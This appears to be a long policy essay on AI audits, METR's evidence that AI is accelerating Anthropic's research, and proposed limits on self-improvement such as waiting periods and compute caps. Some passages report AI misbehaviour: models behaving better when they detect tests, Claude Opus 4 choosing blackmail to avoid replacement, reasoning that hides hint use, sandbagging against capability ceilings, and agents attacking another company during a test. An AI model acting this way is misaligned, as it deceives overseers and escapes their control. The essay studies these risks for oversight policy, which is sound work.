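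Both companies have a legitimate reason to be careful, because an evaluator who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems this year, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The need to protect secrets explains why a company would keep evaluators' devices on its premises, as OpenAI does, but not why it should choose which employees the evaluators may talk to.

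### When a model recognises a test

Even an evaluator with full access to the company learns about a model largely by observing its behavior. A model that can tell when it is being tested, as Astra could about half the time, may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

A model's belief about whether it is being tested can go with a large difference in its behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, and these percentages can't be used to estimate the rate in current ones.

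If a model recognised tests at random, evaluators could correct for it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the tests, it would misbehave in 5% of them, and an evaluator who knew what share it recognised could double the measured rate to get the true one. But the tests that matter most, such as those that give the model an opportunity to sabotage its developers, are probably the easiest to recognise because they are so unlike ordinary work. The true rate could then be many times the measured one.

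More realistic tests help, but it is hard to know when they are realistic enough. In Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, researchers rewrote a similar blackmail scenario several times until Claude Opus 4 stopped mentioning that it might be a test. The model may still have suspected a test without saying so.

Evaluators have the same difficulty whenever they rely on a model's written reasoning. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints to the answers in its test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used the hints, but acknowledged them in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. The problem seems to persist in current models, since Astra writes shorter reasoning when it is observed and Pachocki doubts this kind of monitoring.

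Auditors can still find useful evidence of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. They learn a great deal if the model writes out a plan to cheat and then cheats, but much less if its chain of thought contains nothing suspicious.

Auditors can partly avoid both problems by examining records of real work inside the company, because a model has less reason to suspect a test during an ordinary task. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use. Nobody can do this from outside the company, which is a strong practical argument for giving auditors deep access.

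### What bank supervision can teach

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison with bank supervisors works against Anthropic. He notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with what an AI company produces.

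The difference in power between bank examiners and METR is larger. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them entry or edit the report they send to the regulator. If the examiners find something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to change it.

Even with those powers, bank supervision has failed badly. Dozens of examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its trading units lost over $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that unit but missed chances to examine it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to make the bank fix them.

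Examiners can also become too comfortable with the people they examine. In a 2009 review for the New York Fed, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found that the Fed's supervisors were too deferential to banks. An evaluator who shares an office with Anthropic's staff, and may want a job there, faces the same pressure to defer. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

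### Who pays, who chooses and what happens next

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce also declines payment for the OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. To thezvi, Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

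An auditor who refuses payment depends less on the company, but the company can still decide whom to invite and whether to invite them again. OpenAI, for instance, must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication could help attackers, but a long one could keep the public from learning about a danger while it lasts.

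If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on all frontier companies, auditors would not need to write favourable reports to be invited back. Companies could still pick the more lenient regulator if they had a choice. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished.

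At present, AI companies have to do very little after a bad audit finding. METR (2026) did expect Anthropic to revise its February risk report after METR's review. The August report raised a more important question, whether the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found this plausible, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic promised its own report on where it stood relative to the threshold. Under its current policy, the company decides what crossing the threshold means and what to do about it.

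Courts can force a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, which evaluators cannot do, but usually only after the harm has happened. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

State lawmakers have tried three ways of making audits more dependable. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would instead have let AI developers volunteer for certification by private bodies approved by the attorney general, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm from its model. AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would require auditors to enrol on a public register and let people report auditors' misconduct to the state,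 but it would not by itself make any AI company undergo an audit.

Of the three approaches, only the Illinois one covers companies that would rather not be audited. Under the California certification plan, certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, which is the weakness that Countrywide exploited. Illinois's audits are annual, however, which is slow for an industry in which a safety test turned into an attack on another company within days. If the auditors only compare a company with its own safety framework, a company can also pass by weakening the framework. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened theirs for competitive reasons. The first audits are due in 2028, but OpenAI considers a rapid series of advances conceivable in 2027.

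## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Amodei wants American law to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits gain time only if AI models are making AI research faster, or soon will. METR, which has seen Anthropic's internal data, thinks they already are. It is much less certain how large the effect is and whether it will keep growing.

### A small model of the feedback loop

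Suppose AI models do all the research, so that better software also means better researchers. Let S stand for the quality of the software, and suppose it grows at the rate

growth rate of S = k × S^(r−1)

where k sets the starting speed and r measures the returns to research. Each time S doubles, the AI researchers get 2^r times as much done. But they have also used up the easier discoveries, and the model assumes that the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last. The net effect is to multiply the growth rate by 2^r ÷ 2, which is 2^(r−1).

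If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and S doubles at a steady pace. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and at r = 0.7 it takes about 23% more. These differences compound over ten doublings, the number needed to make the software about a thousand times better. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
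|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Under 2 months | Just under 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 39 months | About 15 years |

The model leaves out computing power. An AI researcher may think of a new training method in minutes, but testing it means training models, which can occupy chips for days or weeks. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments and 40% on thinking and coding. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.6 times. If thinking and coding took no time at all, the speedup would be about 1.7 times.

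A shortage of chips can also turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. Suppose research output depends on AI labour to the power 0.7 and computing power for experiments to the power 0.3, and the company can't get more chips. Only the labour grows with S, so an r of 1.2 falls to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. Better researchers may work around the shortage, for instance by choosing more informative experiments, running smaller ones or writing code that gets more out of each chip, but nobody knows how far that can go.

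### What METR found at Anthropic

People still do part of the research at every company, so nobody can observe r directly. In its November study, METR examined whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, and how much of any speedup is due to AI.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and staff interviews avoided some topics, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

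Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed about the answer.

Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

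The result also depends on how METR does the calculation. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

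METR says the acceleration could be smaller than it looks, because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions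 would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. It therefore sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The lack of obstacles is the finding most relevant to the feedback loop, because scarce computing power is one of the main things that could keep r below 1. It is also among the least secure findings, because METR's view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

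### Anthropic's filing and its research index

A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic amended the filing for its stock market listing to disclose that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Dean Ball notes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on the study and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. A company has legal reasons to be careful in such a filing, but also reasons to disclose a risk early, so the wording is weak evidence of exactly when Anthropic would cross it.

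In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, extrapolated from the data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (thezvi quotes him). But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and six months of data is a short record for predicting the next sixteen. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, so it could rise even if the projects Claude leads take as long as they did before.

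Anthropic also reports, in *When AI builds itself*, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase in code still implies a large gain. He applies several standard economic models, and in all of them the individual researcher becomes more than twice as productive. The gain in productivity can be much smaller than the increase in code. For instance, if research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would give twice the output. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

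The largest numbers come from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and its earlier research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it could be consistent with METR's own estimate. A company that did 55% of its research 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, would go about twice as fast overall.

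METR's study led some forecasters to revise their predictions sharply. Lifland had expected an AI that can take over AI research in about 2030, and now expects it in 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like this one at about 4%. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, forecasters at the AI Futures Project now put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. METR's study was the biggest single influence on their revision, according to the group, so much of the change rests on conclusions whose best evidence is still secret. thezvi, who takes the danger seriously, still thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is less likely than not.

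### Why the loop may be weaker than it looks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI mainly automates short research tasks and that research has diminishing returns. If he is right, automating more short tasks will help less and less, because people still have to choose which problems to work on and fit the results together. His argument would weaken if AI could do longer tasks. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the length of tasks AI can do to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months.

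METR has also tested what AI can do without human help, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements that together cut the training time to one thirty-third, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, at a cost of around $2,500, and that most of that time went to ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work independently from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, that sum would buy gains of about 4%. The agents contributed little. This supports Naam's view of autonomous research, but METR did not test people and AI working together, which seems to produce most of Anthropic's gains.

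The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas stress that each unit of progress costs more and more. If a point on a capability index costs twice as much as it did a year ago, a company that quadruples its spending will still progress twice as fast. From outside, this could look like a feedback loop, but the acceleration would end when investors stopped paying for it.

The simplest rival explanation is that Anthropic is going faster because it has more computing power. According to Hyperdimensional, some sceptics of METR's study, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, complained of a lack of rigour or pointed out that spending on compute is growing even faster than capability. METR's answer covers only training compute. Ball, who also works at OpenAI but writes for himself, replies that Anthropic needs inference compute too, to run the AI systems that write its code,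 design its experiments and produce training data. Every frontier company has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

Ball's point is consistent with METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration, because the AI uses the inference compute to do its work. But if Anthropic gets more research done by running more copies of its models, the gains will continue only as long as it can afford more chips. A self-sustaining loop would need each new model to do more research with the same chips.

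A new method can also speed up progress without any feedback. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. People could have invented those without AI's help. The newer acceleration at Anthropic may be different, but METR had only about a year of data to distinguish a lasting change from another one-off invention.

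In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models the feedback loop between AI and AI research to examine whether it could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. METR's finding at Anthropic does not settle that question, since AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more. Even a single doubling could make it harder for safety research to keep up.

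### Weak and strong recursion

The dispute is older than METR's study. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a disagreement between observers who see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and those who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Ball thinks people confuse two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. In strong recursion, which others call full recursive self-improvement, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball believes no technology has ever done this. He reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost no evidence of strong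 recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified those tasks, based on goals that managers had set.

Ball's distinction helps determine who is in control, but it is a poor guide to speed. His two kinds of recursion differ in how much people direct the work, whereas r depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. A company whose managers approve every research direction could still have an r above 1, and a fully autonomous system could run out of good ideas and slow down. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress in the coming year than any so far and make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous.

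The boundary is also hard to find in practice. Ball wants people to keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and would support laws to ensure it. As Claude leads more of Anthropic's research, the people supervising it will have less time to examine each decision, and nobody could tell from a benchmark score when their approval had become a formality.

### What follows for limits on self-improvement

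A government can set a limit, such as a waiting period or a cap on research compute, before this dispute is settled. The time the limit gains depends on how much AI is helping. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, a rule that removed all of AI's help would stretch a year's progress to about 20 months if progress is now twice as fast as before, to less than 15 months if it is 1.3 times as fast, and to nearly 26 months if it is three times as fast. A real rule would remove only part of AI's help, so it would gain less time. But if the feedback loop is getting stronger, the rule would also postpone larger, later speedups.

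Anyone who thinks AI barely speeds up research should expect a limit on self-improvement to delay companies only slightly. They can still object that the limit would be a nuisance, or that the delay would be too short to justify enforcing it, but they can't also claim that it would set AI progress back by years.

Ball can make a stronger objection without contradicting himself, because he considers weak recursion one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology. He favours embedded evaluators and audits, but thinks a ban on using AI to improve AI would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials. It could also make AI less safe, since every frontier company uses AI to monitor its agents, protect its systems and study alignment. Lawmakers could exempt safety research from a limit, but as Ball points out, research on alignment and on how models work can also make models more capable.

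## How would limits on self-improvement work, and how much time would they gain?

A government that wants to slow recursive self-improvement can restrict the AI models that a company's researchers use, through waiting periods, age limits or capability ceilings. It can also restrict the computing power that their research consumes, by capping it or by requiring the company to reserve a minimum share of its computing power for other work.

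### Waiting periods

Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. A law has to draw a line somewhere between such routine help and full recursive self-improvement, but nobody has a good definition of research that is too autonomous. A waiting period avoids this problem by restricting new models instead of particular kinds of research.

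1. A company finishes a frontier model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable. Researchers carry on with the older models.
3. When the period ends, the new model can join the research. A qualified agency could make the period much longer if it saw a need.

Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days, though the company may extend it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei believes that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, with good reason, because people looking for flaws in a new model need to use it.

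The word "significantly" in the first step creates a loophole. Suppose the law applied to any model that scored at least 3 points higher on a capability index than its predecessor. A company could improve its model 1 point at a time and immediately use each update in research. After six updates, the model would have gained 6 points without a waiting period. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed a waiting period.

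The safety exemption creates another loophole. A safety team could use the new model to write code or training data, which capability researchers could then use without touching the model themselves. A rule about who may use a model therefore also needs to cover where its output may go.

techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The blogger uses coding agents every day and gives them a file of written rules. One agent twice published changes in spite of a rule in capital letters, and he thinks a 14-day embargo inside a single company is much the same kind of rule. A company can make it stronger by blocking capability researchers' accounts from the new model, so that nobody has to remember the rule. This would not help with the safety staff, who need access.

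### Age limits and capability ceilings

The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version in which companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for their work, so the public would have some experience with it before it helped build anything stronger. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

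An age limit is fairly easy to check, because a company's records show when a training run ended. But companies keep adjusting models after the main run, and the limit would have little effect if a company could retrain a nine-month-old model every week and still count it as nine months old. A model's age therefore has to be counted from the last change that made it more capable. An age limit also wouldn't stop the company from running many more copies of the old model.

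A model's age is also a poor measure of its danger. If a company makes a sudden leap in capability, the resulting model will be just as capable nine months later. A capability ceiling would instead limit companies to using models that score below a set level on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ceiling could rise over time or stay fixed, though the AI Futures Project thinks a single country could keep a fixed ceiling only if that ceiling were fairly high.

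A ceiling gives a company that wants to use a stronger model a reason to make that model do badly on the test. Auditors could train a copy of the model further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

Under either rule, auditors have to recognise AI research. A model that designs a new training method is clearly doing AI research, but a model that repairs a fault in a data centre's software may also be speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to judge such cases with some practice. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

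### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

Another of the group's proposals would let researchers use any model but leave them very little computing power. Each company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, or donate that 25% to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

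Companies could still earn money from their chips, which makes the rule easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle. But serving customers can also advance a company's research. A company could sell access to its models to a friendly firm, let the firm generate millions of worked solutions to programming problems, and buy them back as training data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems, and not to train on anything they save while serving customers.

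If the customer share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, since a company could not train anything. The group suggests this as a stopgap while officials prepare something better. Even then, staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that expected the rule could generate training data in advance.

The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies mistakenly used all of it for capability research. Auditors would then adjust the publication rules until the work produced progress on safety without much progress on capability, and the government would raise the share towards 25%.

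### A 15% cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later AI Futures proposal, would directly limit each company's capability research to 15% of its compute from January 2027. The limit would cover experiments, training, producing and filtering data, and any use of AI models for those purposes. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

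Their imaginary company initially spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that look for misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% is idle. Capping capability research at 15% would free 49 percentage points. If the company divided these among its other active uses in proportion to their current shares, customers would get about 53% of its compute, and the classifiers and other research about 11% each. In Larsen and Dean's example of a reallocated company, the cut is smaller, and 19% stays in capability research.

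The cap would leave researchers with less than a quarter of the compute they had, but AI progress would probably slow by a much smaller factor. The company could still use the models it has already trained in its research, and researchers would cancel their least promising experiments first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than the share suggests.

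The cap is also a share of a growing total. If the company's compute doubles every six months, then after about a year 15% of the new total will equal the 64% of the old total that the researchers had before the cap. From then on, they will have more compute than they had before the cap, although less than they would have had without it.

The economist Li Gan has published a model that makes it possible to put these effects together. In it, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so a quarter of the compute gives half the pace. Total compute doubles every six months, which means that the amount of research a fixed share can support doubles every twelve. Take again the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI needs 18 months at full speed to get from automated software engineering to outperforming top experts. Under the cap, it would take T months, where

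2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ √(15/64)

This gives T ≈ 27, a delay of about nine months. If the company's total compute stayed the same, research that took 18 months without the cap would take about 37 with it, so growth in compute removes about half of the delay. A government that wanted to prevent this could lower the cap every few months or limit the company's total compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers a different kind of limit, slower growth in compute, and finds a more proportional effect. It tracks the length of tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take people. If compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast, so a length that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, and that better software alone can't drive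 a feedback loop. If that is right, lawmakers who want a lasting slowdown should pay more attention to how fast companies add chips than to how they divide them.

### The modelled delays

AI Futures has estimated how long several of these limits would delay the arrival of an AI that can fully automate AI research and of one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Limit | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
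|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
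| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI makes progress extremely fast | About a year |

The estimates for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty ranges. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate that Larsen and Dean published quickly, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

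A waiting period delays the second milestone more than the first because the delays accumulate. When a new model starts helping with research later, its successor arrives later and then has to wait too. The six-week delay does not accumulate because it postpones only one training run. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates even this delay.

Lifland made two generous assumptions about the 60 to 90-day waiting period. The first is that the rule starts in January 2027, although that is a month away and no such law exists. The second is that it covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A later or narrower law would gain less time, and so would any waiting period if the feedback loop is weaker than assumed.

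In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On these estimates, the waiting period he recommends would provide less than six months. To gain the time he wants, the agency would probably have to make the period much longer or combine it with another limit.

### Slowing down now or later

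A cap on research compute takes effect immediately, however much of the research AI is doing. A waiting period matters only to the extent that the new model would have been a better researcher than the old one. At first the two models may be almost equally useful, but the gap can become very large if models are improving quickly.

Suppose the help researchers get from the newest model doubles at a steady rate. The table shows the share of that help they would keep if they could use only an older model.

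| Time for the newest model's help to double | 14 days old | 3 months old | 9 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 97% | 84% | 59% |
| 6 months | 95% | 71% | 35% |
| 2 months | 85% | 35% | 4% |

A 14-day rule makes little difference in any of these cases. A nine-month rule is a serious restriction at today's speeds, and in a very fast takeoff it would remove nearly all the benefit of each new model. The rule would also slow the doubling, so a company subject to it would take longer to reach the bottom row, if it got there at all.

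The AI Futures Project expects the same difference between its own proposals. Compared with minimum compute shares, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress while AI is relatively weak and slower progress once it is strong. The group hopes this will make an age limit acceptable to people who doubt the feedback loop. A cap lacks this advantage, because it takes the same compute from research even if the doubters are right.

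Time gained late is probably more valuable than time gained early. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason. A laboratory that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it otherwise would have had, so it can move past that level faster. felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax on research compute.

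Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters most. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether aggressive limits would do good today. They agree that aggressive limits should start once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their individual median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They also agree on trying moderate limits immediately, so that companies and officials get practice.

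A waiting period looks like the better first law, because it would slow development only slightly if the feedback loop is weak and more if the loop is strong. It would not be enough if current models are already too dangerous for their developers to contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test that a waiting period would have allowed.

### Telling safety research from capability research

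Most of these limits treat safety research more leniently than capability research, but the two are often hard to tell apart. For example, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, as part of his alignment work at OpenAI. An auditor in 2017 could in good faith have exempted it as safety research, but it became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT possible and one of the most commercially important advances of the decade.

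Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research. They would count any work that improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. People and AI systems would work together to classify the entries in the company's records. This broad definition makes cheating harder, but it would put a lot of useful alignment work under the 15% cap, where it would compete with training runs for the same chips. A narrow definition would protect that work but also let more capability research through.

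The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with the 25% safety share, so auditors would mostly not have to judge what the research was for. They would only have to check that it had been published, which is much easier. Suppose a company used this compute to find a way to train models 5% more cheaply. It would pay for all the experiments, but its competitors could read the result and save the same 5%. The company would gain no lead, so it would have little reason to use the safety share this way.

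A company that has to publish everything may avoid experiments on its newest models and code for fear of revealing its methods, yet these may be the most useful safety experiments. The group would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would see the complete records and make sure that companies still published any advance in capability. A government that wants to slow AI may not welcome this, because it would spread the advance to everyone.

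The group thinks another approach is about as promising. Companies could keep their safety research private, while auditors confirmed that it was safety research and estimated how much each company would gain by using the results in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the required share to account for this gain. That would protect secrets, but auditors would have to forecast the commercial value of research, which the companies themselves often misjudge.

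A waiting period has no equivalent of the publication rule, so someone must judge whether each project qualifies for the safety exemption. The new model would also use its full capabilities on the exempt work. A regulator could combine the waiting period with the publication rule by exempting only safety research that the company publishes.

### Where the compute for safety research should come from

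The minimum shares would shift compute from capability research to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether it would be better to take that compute from customers. His example company devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and with that split it would complete the takeoff in 18 months. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without reducing the services customers would receive during those 18 months by more than 11.5%, and without delaying any capability by more than a year.

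Taking the compute from capability research slows progress, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival date of every new capability unchanged. Slower progress gives researchers longer to learn about safety before each new level, but the company also spends more months at each level with a model that might go wrong. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research ends.

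In Gan's baseline, the regulator does best to take the compute from customers and spend more of it early, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The two results are more alike than they look. In models like this one, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

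where H is the total hazard, added up over the whole period. H falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so in both cases the extra safety research removes about half of the hazard. The best rule that also slowed capability research would lower the final probability by less than one percentage point more.

The reduction comes entirely from extra research rather than extra time, which counts against the assumption that safety requires delay. The result also conflicts with the 70% minimum for customers, which would protect the same compute that Gan would take.

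But the result depends on how the chips can be used once AI outperforms the top experts and his company no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the freed chips at once, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so every month of delay deprives them of a lot of compute and they do better to give up some now. If the chips suit only training, customers gain much less from an early finish, and some compute should come from capability research as well. The answer changes when the customers' later share is about 63.5%.

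The result also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the company's compute, the share it has at Larsen and Dean's imaginary company. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research is the cheaper choice even if customers could later use every chip. The real figures may therefore support the AI Futures Project's approach more than the baseline does.

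Gan presents the probabilities as a scenario based on people's judgements of risk, so they are not forecasts. He assumes that safety research reliably produces knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, and that how compute is divided stops affecting the danger once the takeoff ends. MIRI would reject both assumptions. If alignment needs ideas nobody has had yet, doubling the compute may not halve the hazard, and time may matter more than the model implies.

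### What should trigger a limit

Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and an international agreement, whereas he reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate the agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would let development resume as slowly as competition with China allowed. Larsen and Dean also expect the year gained by a 15% cap to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

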